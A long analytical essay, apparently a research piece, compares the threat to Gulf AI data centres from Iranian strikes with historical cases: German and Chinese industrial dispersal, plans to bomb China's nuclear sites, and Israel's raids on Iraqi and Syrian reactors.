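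Amazon was more optimistic in public than in its advice to customers. In April the head of AWS, Matt Garman, told Forbes the company remained "extremely bullish" about its partnerships in the region. Later that month, AWS was telling customers in the UAE to move everything they could elsewhere. These positions are compatible, because a company can expect the Gulf to be profitable in ten years and still think its customers' data is unsafe there today. But Garman's optimism is weak evidence of how much Amazon will build while the danger lasts.

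The war also delayed projects that drones had not hit. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up some supplies, but heavy demand from data-centre builders elsewhere also caused shortages. Gok warned against treating the war as the main influence on the Gulf's AI plans. Investors also doubt whether the region can find enough customers for so many data centres.

Higher security costs could matter more over time, because the more a company spends on protection and insurance, the less reason it has to choose the Gulf over somewhere safer. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, which relays a later Responsible Statecraft article, says these costs might lead companies to consider Singapore or India. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs thought the Gulf could still become a leading regional technology centre but would find it harder to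 become a global one. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council expected the region's sovereign wealth funds to keep attracting large technology companies anyway.

Nobody has published the insurance premiums or the cost of the proposed defences, so it is hard to say when they would make a project no longer worthwhile. Cheap land and electricity might offset some of these costs. The UAE could also pay for the defences, since it wants the campus partly to move its economy away from oil.

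### Governments and companies

Companies reacted faster than the UAE government, though moving data takes much less time than redesigning a five-gigawatt campus. Within hours of the first strike, AWS was recommending that customers use other regions, and many moved within weeks. Emirati officials reportedly began reviewing their plans early in the war, but six months later they had not published a new design.

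Companies can also move some of their operations abroad. A bank can run its software from Europe, and a developer can build its next data centre in India. The Emirati government has to protect the country, and it would lose much of the benefit of an AI industry that moved away. It therefore has more reason to pay for bunkers and air defences, while companies have more reason to keep copies of their systems elsewhere and postpone new investment.

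Some of these differences arise because technology companies, as CSIS points out, have no armies or air defences and cannot move their data centres. CSIS recommends that the United States threaten to treat attacks on critical American companies as attacks on the country itself. It also suggests sharing more intelligence with the companies and having the government act as backup insurer if private insurers won't pay for war damage. The first measure would be a counter-threat, while the other two would help companies endure attacks it failed to deter.

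Government rules sometimes made it harder for companies to respond. Gulf states require some sensitive data to stay inside their borders, which gives them legal control over it but can prevent its owner from copying it somewhere safer. AWS had to advise customers to consider these rules when choosing a new region. Schneider suggests keeping copies of important data outside the Middle East, under the legal control of the Gulf state that owns it. This would have protected data stored only in Bahrain, though host countries would have to agree not to interfere with the copies.

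G42 is a company with close ties to the Emirati state, so its response is partly a company's and partly a state's. An American cloud company could decide that the Gulf had become too dangerous for its next project, but G42 could hardly do so without the government's agreement. Both G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, have announced plans to harden their sites but have given no details.

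### Why the UAE did not give in

The UAE publicly rejected the kind of break Iran was demanding. In October its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote that "Our commitments to the United States remain firm" and that major investments were moving ahead.

The UAE had little reason to think that complying would make it safe. Iran attacked Gulf states that hosted American forces, and expelling American AI companies would not remove those forces, so q, the chance of harm after compliance, would remain high. Ghalibaf's offer was also vague about which companies counted as complicit, so a government that cut off one company could not be sure that Iran would be satisfied.

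V, the loss from giving in, was very high. The UAE would have had to break the promises that had won it American chips and abandon a project worth tens of billions of dollars. It might also have angered the United States, which helped defend it. Washington and Tehran were making opposite demands, and Washington could offer much more. The UAE would probably have chosen the United States even if Iran's threats had been more precise.

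Even so, if the UAE builds bunkers and buys interceptors, and companies invest less, Iran's threats will have made its neighbours' AI industry more expensive without getting them to change sides. That may be enough for a state that mainly wants to punish its enemies' partners.

### Cloud outages and interrupted training

The drones hit general cloud facilities that served banks, shops and public bodies. Some AI services also went down. Those AWS listed as affected include Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build their own. But there is no evidence that the strikes interrupted the training of a leading model.

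The successful evacuation of Amazon's customers is more encouraging for companies that run finished models than for those training new ones. A cloud company can move customers one at a time, and each may need only a few servers, though AWS warned after the first strike that extra demand in the undamaged zones could cause delays. A large training run needs many thousands of chips at once. Its owner could keep copies of the unfinished model in another country, but could continue training only if a comparable cluster were free.

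Iran's purpose also differed from the one MAIM assumes. It attacked during a war to punish support for its enemies, and it did not ask anyone to stop a training run or limit what an AI system could do. Even Ghalibaf objected to particular companies' part in the war, and his demand would presumably have allowed the UAE to build the same data centres with other partners.

The UAE's new design might work differently against a rival trying to stop a particular AI project than against Iran. Iran could punish the UAE by hitting almost any American-linked building, so spreading the campus out would give it more targets, though each would be worth less. A state trying to stop a training run would have to find the right cluster and keep it disabled. Dispersal could thwart that state only if the developer could continue the run at the surviving sites.

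## Wartime Germany and Maoist China disperse their industry

The UAE has not yet built its network of data centres, so nobody knows what splitting up the original campus will cost. Germany and China both scattered much of their industry at great expense, Germany in 1944, when it was already under attack, and China from 1964, in preparation for a war that never happened.

### German aircraft factories in 1944

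Before the Second World War, German planners took the precaution of putting new aircraft plants in open country and usually split each one into several buildings spread over 30 or 40 acres. In 1942 the Air Ministry finished a plan to disperse the whole industry, but the High Command disliked it because it was defensive, and manufacturers thought it costly and inefficient. The general order to disperse came only in February 1944, when American bombers with fighter escorts were hitting factories deep inside Germany.

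The fullest account of what followed is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The survey's investigators visited the factories, interrogated managers and collected production records. They found that officials had planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones and had created about 300 by the end of the war. The number of engine plants rose from about 51 to 249 between April and August 1944. Before a move, companies often ran extra shifts to stockpile parts so that assembly could continue while the machines were in transit.

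The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942, according to the Survey's 1945 summary, reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987). Dispersal explains only part of this increase. Germany had planned it months earlier, and its factories had ample spare capacity, since most had been working a single shift. Germany also concentrated on fighters, which are smaller than bombers, so the total weight of aircraft rose less than the number.

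The Survey estimated that Germany made 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944 and lost the production of another 18,000. It attributed about half the loss to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, dispersal reduced production by about 9,000 aircraft, or 13 per cent of the 71,000 Germany might otherwise have made. But the Survey also judged that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left the factories where they were. Both judgements are rough because they depend on a guess about what an undisturbed industry would have produced.

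Karl Frydag, who ran the industry's main aircraft committee, estimated that dispersal required 20 per cent more workers for jobs such as transport, inspection and keeping track of parts. Experienced managers were scarce, and toolmakers could not equip so many small plants quickly. Design changes became much harder, because every plant that made a part had to change its tools. An AI developer would have less trouble with design changes, since it can send new code to all its sites at once.

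Dispersal hid production well. The Allies estimated that Germany would make 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the real number. Messerschmitt built wooden factories in forests, with green roofs under the treetops, and the Allies never found the exact location of any of them.

### Underground factories and broken connections

Messerschmitt gave the Survey a comparison of a forest factory at Gauting with an underground one at Kematen. The forest factory took two months to build. The underground factory cost nearly six times as much, was still unfinished after ten months, and had less than half the productive floor space. But it lost no working time to air raids, while the forest factory lost 50 hours a month. Such comparisons leave out the worst harm of going underground, which was to the concentration-camp prisoners Germany used to dig and work in tunnels. Thousands of them died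 at the Nordhausen complex alone.

Daimler-Benz moved some of its engine production into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. The rock protected the machines from bombs, but the mine took its electricity from the local network, and bomb damage to nearby power plants often interrupted work. In March 1945 bombers attacked a railway bridge close to the mine and damaged the mine's power cables, water supply, road and railway, without doing serious harm inside. The managers concluded that an underground factory was "a hopeless undertaking" unless it had its own power and water and made and assembled more of its parts on site.

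Aircraft production as a whole had the same weakness. Trains carried parts between the scattered factories, and by the end of 1944 Allied attacks on transport had left assembly plants short of engines and other components. Germany began to concentrate production again, this time in enormous concrete bunkers. Two were about half complete when the war ended.

Germany could not easily disperse its synthetic fuel plants, which were huge, interconnected complexes. The largest was at Leuna. After the first big attack in May 1944, several thousand workers restored some production in about ten days, but the bombers soon came back. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, Leuna averaged 9 per cent of its capacity between the May attack and the end of the war. Keeping production that low took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights, though an attacker with accurate modern missiles would need far fewer.

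A large AI training cluster is more like Leuna than like an aircraft factory. An assembly line can run for weeks on a stock of parts, but chips in a training run need continuous electricity and constantly exchange data. If a developer split the run among several sites, a broken power line or data link could interrupt it almost immediately. The equipment may also be harder to salvage, because most of it is electrical. German machine tools often survived when a building collapsed on them, but fire easily destroyed their motors and electrical controls.

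### The Third Front

In 1964 Mao Zedong feared war with the United States, which was getting more involved in Vietnam and had bases along China's Pacific flank. China had also fallen out with the Soviet Union, its former protector. A military report that spring warned that too much Chinese industry was in a few large cities that bombers could reach. Mao wanted a second industrial base in the remote mountains of the west and south-west, the "third front", so that China could keep fighting if it lost the coast, the first front.

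Barry Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) describes a "huge self-sufficient industrial base area" that would serve as a strategic reserve in wartime. Naughton dates the programme from 1964 to 1971, although some construction continued until about 1980. The government kept it top secret for many years. Chinese writers later began to discuss its costs, but Naughton found their accounts indirect and anecdotal.

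Planners ordered factories to be built near mountains, spread out and hidden, and they put some of the most sensitive work in caves. The Second Automobile Works, which made trucks, scattered its workshops among valleys around Shiyan in central China. About 15 million people worked on the Third Front. According to Chinese figures, it took roughly 40 per cent of national construction spending from the mid-1960s to 1980.

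Much of this spending was inefficient. *The Afterlives of the Third Front* explains that planners chose remote, inaccessible places for military rather than economic reasons. Factories had to bring in workers, provide their housing and welfare facilities, and move goods over long distances. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, critics treated the programme as an economic anachronism, and the government closed, merged or moved many plants.

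The loss is hard to separate from the damage the Cultural Revolution did to the economy in the same years. China would also have built some industry inland without the fear of war, and the programme left railways and industrial towns in poor provinces. But a large part of the spending went on protection that China never used.

### American plans to attack China's nuclear sites

While China was building its first atomic bomb, the United States considered how to stop it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the discussions from declassified American documents. In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser reported that Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its programme. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject in Moscow that July, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest in joint action.

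In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could really fly to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. In December the US Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for air attacks with conventional bombs. The plan required a great many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack.

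Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of these options in April 1964. He thought an attack would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. He expected that China would probably then restart it, put facilities underground and strengthen its air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. In addition, the United States might not have found all the important sites.

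He was right to worry about the intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and mistakenly believed that Baotou had a reactor to make it. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Satellites and spy planes had photographed that plant, but analysts still thought it was behind schedule months after it had begun producing the uranium.

On 15 September 1964 President Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation not to attack without provocation. Burr and Richelson suggest that he wanted to avoid war with China, and that the coming election and the lack of Soviet support probably mattered too. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

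Burr and Richelson rely on American evidence, which does not establish how much Beijing knew about the secret planning. Chinese leaders could have learned a good deal from the press. In August 1963 Kennedy said publicly that he wanted to "take some steps now" to make a nuclear-armed China less likely. That autumn the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to prevent it by whatever means.

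According to Chinese histories of the nuclear programme, officials considered in September 1964 postponing the test until they had built safer facilities inland. Mao preferred to test early, reasoning that the bomb was meant to frighten enemies. If these accounts are accurate, China chose to accelerate because it expected the bomb to protect it sooner than dispersal would.

### Soviet threats in 1969

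Beijing certainly knew about the next threat. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. *Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, a paper by the American research organisation CNA, describes how Moscow then combined offers of talks with hints that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. Beijing dismissed the hints at first but began to take them seriously that summer, as reports emerged that Soviet officials were asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike.

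China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Its leaders left Beijing by October, and border talks began that month. It is unclear whether Moscow meant to attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* cites American intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a pre-emptive strike, which does not show that they had decided on one.

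The threat seems to have helped bring China into talks. China had little to lose by complying (V, in the earlier notation, was small) because Moscow was asking for talks rather than for China's nuclear weapons. The two countries did not reach a conclusive settlement for more than a decade, and China did not pause its nuclear programme. An American military assessment on the Nautilus Institute's website records two Chinese nuclear tests in 1969, including the country's first underground one. Both took place in September, during the crisis.

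### Duplicate nuclear plants

As part of the Third Front, China built a second set of nuclear facilities in Sichuan, in the south-west. A plant at Heping enriched uranium, like the one at Lanzhou, and a reactor at Guangyuan made plutonium, like the one at Jiuquan in the north-west. China also moved its weapons designers to Sichuan. At Fuling, workers began hollowing out a mountain in 1967 for another plutonium reactor. The government cancelled the project in 1984, before the reactor ever ran.

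The duplicate plants did not delay China's first atomic bomb in 1964 or its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, because the original plants supplied both. The duplicates may have slowed later work by taking money and engineers, but they also gave China more capacity to make weapons material, so the spending was not all for protection.

The plants at Heping and Guangyuan did little to protect China's nuclear programme when the danger was greatest. In 1969 China still relied on Lanzhou and Jiuquan, and a successful Soviet strike on those two sites would have set the programme back severely. Once Heping and Guangyuan were working in the 1970s, an attacker would have had to destroy both the old and new plants to stop production. Nobody tried, so it remains unknown how well the new plants would have protected the programme in an attack.

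### Insurance or a reply to a threat?

Germany spaced its factory buildings apart before the war as a precaution, when no one was yet bombing them. Its general dispersal order of February 1944 was a response to attacks already under way. China's Third Front began mainly as a precaution. Mao was preparing for a much larger war than a strike on China's nuclear sites, and there is little evidence that he was prompted by Washington's first serious look at such a strike a year earlier. The programme sped up again after the border fighting of 1969, and that second wave looks more like a response to a particular enemy.

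A government that waits for a specific threat may not have enough time to disperse its industry. The 1969 crisis lasted about seven months, from the first fighting to the talks, while China worked on Fuling for 17 years without finishing it. Germany dispersed its factories within months only because it had spare buildings and machines and could order people to move. But dispersing in advance can cost too much. China directed a large share of its investment to places where industry was expensive to run, although Germany spent fairly little on spacing out buildings at new sites.

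A remote site would hamper a data centre less than it did a truck factory, because a data centre sends out data rather than heavy goods. Power would be a greater problem than transport, since a gigawatt-scale site in the mountains needs a large power station nearby or long transmission lines, and an attacker could hit either. A steel mill can stay useful for decades, but AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a duplicate cluster would make a poor reserve unless its owner used it from the day it opened.

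## Iraq and Syria after their reactors were bombed

Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and another in Syria in September 2007, before either had started running. Iraq then built a much larger nuclear programme in secret, while Syria, as far as anyone knows, never built another reactor.

### A reactor under inspection

In 1969 Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), promising not to build nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but by 1971 it was considering a bomb. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005), Iraq later asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell it a 70-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, which was much less suited to making plutonium.

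Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ by a factor of eight. Reiter says even the most sophisticated bomb design, which may have been beyond Iraq, needs about 5 kilograms. The table shows how long Osirak would have taken to produce that much at each estimated rate.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2½ years |
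| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | About 8 months |

Iraq would also have had to hide the work. French technicians were at the reactor all the time and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were due to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than normal research, and France supplied the fuel.

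Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and other critics thought Iraq could still have cheated. Iraq had kept inspectors out for some months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and in January 1981 it had imposed a wartime blackout that would have left cameras unable to record anything. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 episode and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. He also points out that France could have stopped supplying more fuel. That seems the stronger safeguard, because it didn't depend on catching Iraq cheating.

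### Iraq goes underground

Israel had already tried to stop the project in April 1979, when its agents set off explosions at a French plant near Toulouse and damaged the reactor cores intended for Iraq. They may also have murdered three engineers. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started, because bombing it later could have caused a meltdown.

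That September, Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison and put him to work on the nuclear programme, which Jafar later ran. Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it.

Iraq also hid its new work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruined reactor and confirm it was out of action. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their factories and to mask the heat they gave off. It also showed them how to build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repair.

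France declined to rebuild Osirak, so Iraq tried to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes a report by American weapons inspectors, which says the loss of the reactor "compelled" Iraq to take this more secretive route. Iraqi engineers tried to enrich uranium with powerful magnets and with fast-spinning centrifuges. In 1985 they also began planning a secret plutonium reactor, but dropped it about three years later after only theoretical studies.

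By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more each year. Iraqi scientists had still not solved several weapon design problems, such as shaping the explosives that compress the bomb's core and making a weapon small enough for a missile.

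The American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 interrupted the country's nuclear programme. Its aircraft missed some nuclear sites, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Concealment protected part of the programme from bombing but not from the inspections and sanctions that followed Iraq's defeat.

### Did the raid buy time?

Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. That is hard to reconcile with Iraq's own schedule. Jafar's target was 1993 or 1994, so a 15-year delay implies that the target would otherwise have been 1978 or 1979, when Osirak was still unfinished.

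Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, claims more narrowly that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which posed scientific and supply problems it could not overcome. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above even Israel's estimate, and underestimates Iraq's progress with enrichment. Iraq also kept finding foreign suppliers in the 1980s, including West German suppliers of centrifuge technology.

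The dispute depends largely on whether Iraq could have evaded the safeguards. If Osirak had started in 1982 and Iraq had diverted plutonium without being caught, it would have had 5 kilograms in 1987 at the CIA's rate, or in 1983 at the French rate. The raid would then have delayed Iraq's supply of bomb material by six to 11 years. If the French would have noticed the diversion and cut off the fuel, the raid removed a source of plutonium that Iraq could never have used. Either way, Iraq could not have made a working bomb as soon as it had the material, because its weapon designs were still unfinished in 1991.

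Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a secret nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. A decade later, Iraq was nevertheless on the verge of being able to build nuclear weapons. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, she adds that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if they later got a better reactor without inspectors, and never meant it to make plutonium for weapons. Defenders of the raid could answer that it still destroyed a training ground, which was a distant step towards a bomb.

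Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before 1981. In 1975 he called the French purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic bomb, and one of his former scientists, Khidhir Hamza, wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Albright, who once wrote an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated his experiences, so his account is doubtful. Braut-Hegghammer does not deny the ambition, but she says in a 2010 article, quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011), that Iraq had no dedicated organisation, staff or funding for weapons before the raid. The 400 scientists in Reiter's figures were therefore probably working on a broader nuclear programme.

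There is good evidence that the raid changed Iraq's behaviour. The timing fits, Saddam gave the raid as his reason, and the new programme was designed to survive another raid. The evidence is weaker that Iraq would have done much less without the raid. Iraq was already at war with Iran, whose 1979 revolution had increased Saddam's interest in a bomb, and he might have expanded the programme a few years later anyway. The war also slowed the programme. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* argues that the fighting, and the debt it left, kept Iraq from pursuing nuclear weapons single-mindedly.

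Kenneth Pollack, who worked on the US National Security Council, argued that the raid delayed Iraq just long enough to keep it from ever getting a bomb. But this defense of the raid depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which Israel could not have foreseen and which led to the war that stopped him. Had he waited five years to invade, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons by then, despite the same delay.

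Regular inspections did not protect Osirak from attack in 1981, so q, the chance of harm despite compliance, looked high to Iraq afterwards. Iraq was not an innocent party, given what Saddam had said about the reactor. But a government in its position could conclude that openness made its programme easier to find without making it safer.

### Syria's secret reactor

Syria hid its reactor from the start. North Korea helped build it at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir Ezzor. The design closely followed North Korea's own plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, according to Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026). The Syrian reactor had no turbine or generator, so it could not have supplied electricity, and it was meant to release its heat into the river.

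Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush in 2007 to bomb Syria's reactor. Bush refused because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning, and Israel bombed the reactor alone that September. The political scientist Vipin Narang told MIT News, in *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, that Syria had been within weeks of finishing it.

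Syria bulldozed the remains of the site and denied that it had been building a reactor there. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had been, but President Bashar al-Assad's government resisted an on-site investigation, and then the civil war prevented one. News.at's *IAEA stellt 73 Tonnen Uran aus Assad-Ära in Syrien sicher* reports that the inquiry resumed only after Assad fell in late 2024.

On 17 July 2026 the new Syrian government wrote to the IAEA about a second site. Inspectors who visited in August had to break down walls and go through narrow passages to reach the material hidden there, according to an Associated Press account in Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building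 nuclear reactor*. At Deir Ezzor, excavation had uncovered cooling equipment that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor.

In September 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said Syria's reactor had been almost complete and could have made material for nuclear weapons (Al-Monitor, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, he said only the fuel remained to be loaded. He did not claim to know what Syria had intended to do with the plutonium.

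Assad's government therefore seems to have kept the fuel for 17 years after it lost the reactor. It may have wanted to preserve the option of starting again, or it may have had no way to get rid of so much uranium without revealing its past nuclear work. Nobody has reported evidence of a second reactor, which is some reason to think Syria gave up, though outsiders missed 73 tonnes of uranium until the new government told them about it. A reactor would be harder to hide than a storehouse, but Syria had nearly finished its reactor before Israel bombed it.

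Israel is still using force and pressure to limit what remains of Syria's nuclear programme. Soha, citing Axios, reports that Israel bombed a site in late 2024 to block its entrances. This may be the site where the IAEA found the uranium. Israel wants the uranium removed from Syria. The United States reportedly brokered an agreement to remove it, but days later Syria's foreign minister said it would stay under Syrian control for peaceful purposes.

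### Why Iraq recovered and Syria did not

Iraq had more resources for rebuilding its nuclear programme than Syria did. It could spend billions of dollars on the programme during a war, and it had several hundred nuclear scientists when Israel attacked. Syria seems to have relied on North Korea for much of the expertise. Yiftah Shapir, an Israeli defence analyst, said in +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* that a Syrian nuclear weapon would have required "decades of work by thousands of technicians that Syria doesn't have". He also thought the raid on Iraq had marked the beginning of Saddam's programme more than its end.

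Foreign supply mattered to both countries. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, say that an attack can stigmatise a programme and make suppliers unwilling to help, as France was with Iraq after 1981. But Iraq bought equipment from other companies and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. North Korea was Syria's only known reactor supplier, and there is no public evidence that it offered Syria another reactor.

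Syria's civil war began in 2011, so it cannot explain why Assad apparently didn't rebuild in the first four years after the 2007 raid. It probably does explain why he didn't later, when he was fighting for survival and losing control of much of the east. Israel may also have made restraint easier for Syria by not acknowledging the raid until 2018, and Assad denied that he had lost a reactor. In 1981, by contrast, Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin publicly defended the attack on Iraq's reactor as having prevented another Holocaust.

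Braut-Hegghammer suggests a more general explanation in a policy brief. Countries with little nuclear technology may find rebuilding too expensive after an attack, while those that have mastered the whole process of making bomb material may speed up their programs. The results for countries in between are mixed. Syria fits this explanation if its technology is judged by its own expertise, but not if it is judged by how close the reactor was to completion. Iraq and Syria are only two cases and differ in many ways, so nobody can say which difference decided the outcome.

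### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. A history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the main factors that made an attack more likely, along with a highly authoritarian target and conflicting foreign policies.

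The estimate for violent conflict was 2.8 times its standard error, which would rarely happen by chance. Fox and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result. This confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps correctly identified the governments that had seriously considered an attack, because that is often a matter of judgement.

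Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programmes from 1942 to 2007 worked. They found that the peacetime attacks had delayed the target's programme, but only modestly, and that wartime attacks were less successful because bombers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

Some of the wartime attacks did cause delays. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, and set back production by a few months. The danger of attack led the Germans to try to move the heavy water and equipment the next year. The shipment was an easier target than the plant, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

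The finding about peacetime attacks rests mostly on two cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps noted in 2012 that the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria were the only such attacks since 1941, and scholars still disagree about whether one of them caused any delay. Reiter is more pessimistic, concluding in a later monograph on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that preventive attacks generally fail to delay their spread.

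Kreps and Fuhrmann also point out that the attacks that caused delays came well before the target was close to a bomb, when they were hardest to justify under international law. An attacker that waits for better evidence of danger gains legitimacy, but by then the target may have more sites and more people who know how to rebuild them.

### Attackers choose their targets

Governments attack when they think an attack will be useful and not too dangerous, so the nuclear programmes they have bombed are not a fair sample of all such programmes, which is a form of selection bias. Fuhrmann observes that when Israel struck Iraq and Syria, neither was about to build a weapon and each had a single vital site. A small raid could therefore do a great deal of damage to either programme.

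Many other planned attacks were never carried out. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi once approved a raid before calling it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States in the 1970s to help attack a South African nuclear plant, but got no encouragement. The United States also decided against attacking North Korea, partly because of the military risks.

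Suppose bombing would delay three of ten nuclear programmes by five years each and the other seven by one year each. If states attack only the first three, a historian who studies those attacks will find an average delay of five years, although the average for all ten would be 2.2 years. The historian would also underestimate the risk of retaliation, because attackers would have avoided the countries most likely to hit back.

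States are also more likely to attack old enemies ruled by authoritarian governments, which may be unusually determined to rebuild. A less hostile country might have stopped after an attack. The record of raids may therefore exaggerate both how easily bombs can damage a programme and how stubbornly governments respond. It also omits states that quietly gave up nuclear plans because they feared an attack.

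It is unclear how much attackers worry about the consequences. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little statistical evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. They concluded that governments will accept serious consequences if the threat seems grave enough. Yet in Fuhrmann's own history, leaders cite these worries, including Bush in 2007 and Indian officials in the 1980s. Both can be true if such worries decide individual cases but don't explain the overall pattern. Still, the statistical result gives potential targets reason not to rely too much on the threat of retaliation.

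### Four ways to pursue a bomb

Narang argues in *Seeking the Bomb* that states choose a strategy for getting nuclear weapons largely by anticipating how outsiders might stop them. He had earlier set out four types of strategy in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017).

| Strategy | What the state does | When Narang expects it | What this implies under threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Develops useful technology but puts off building a bomb | It faces no acute danger, has a protector, or lacks agreement at home | It may stay below the threshold if reassured, or move closer if protection weakens |
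| Sprinting | Builds openly and as fast as it can | It is too strong for others to stop | It carries on, perhaps faster |
| Sheltered pursuit | Builds while a major power tolerates or protects it | A major power needs its help with something else | It relies on its protector and tries to stay useful |
| Hiding | Builds in secret | It is vulnerable and has no protector | It accepts slower progress to avoid discovery |

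Narang reaches these predictions through a series of questions, which Shaw (2022) sets out in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book. Narang first asks whether the state faces an acute threat and, if so, whether an ally has formally promised to defend it. If none has, he asks whether the country's leaders agree on wanting a bomb. Whether outsiders could stop them and whether a major power would shelter them matter only if the leaders agree.

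Narang counts 29 countries that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build them and ten succeeded. He classes Iraq, Syria and Libya as hiders that failed, and South Africa as the only hider to have built a bomb. In IndraStra's *Making Sense of Nuclear Threats* (2017), he says that secrecy makes programmes less efficient and gives outsiders time to find them. Iraq had only one working centrifuge after nine years, which is consistent with this, though the war with Iran and the difficulty of the technology also held it back.

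Israel's 1981 raid probably led Iraq to hide more of its nuclear work. Before the raid, Iraq's main nuclear project was a foreign reactor with many French technicians on site, and Saddam had boasted about its purpose. That looks more like hedging, or at least an attempt to build expertise openly, than a secret weapons program. After the raid, Iraq kept its declared facilities open to inspection and put the weapons work elsewhere. An attack can therefore change a state's strategy as well as delay its program.

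Narang's model correctly classifies more than 85 per cent of historical cases. This is a good result, but predicting new cases would be a harder test, because he knew how the historical ones had turned out. Shaw adds that because Narang studies only countries that explored nuclear weapons, his theory cannot explain why most countries never did.

### Which of these would an AI power resemble?

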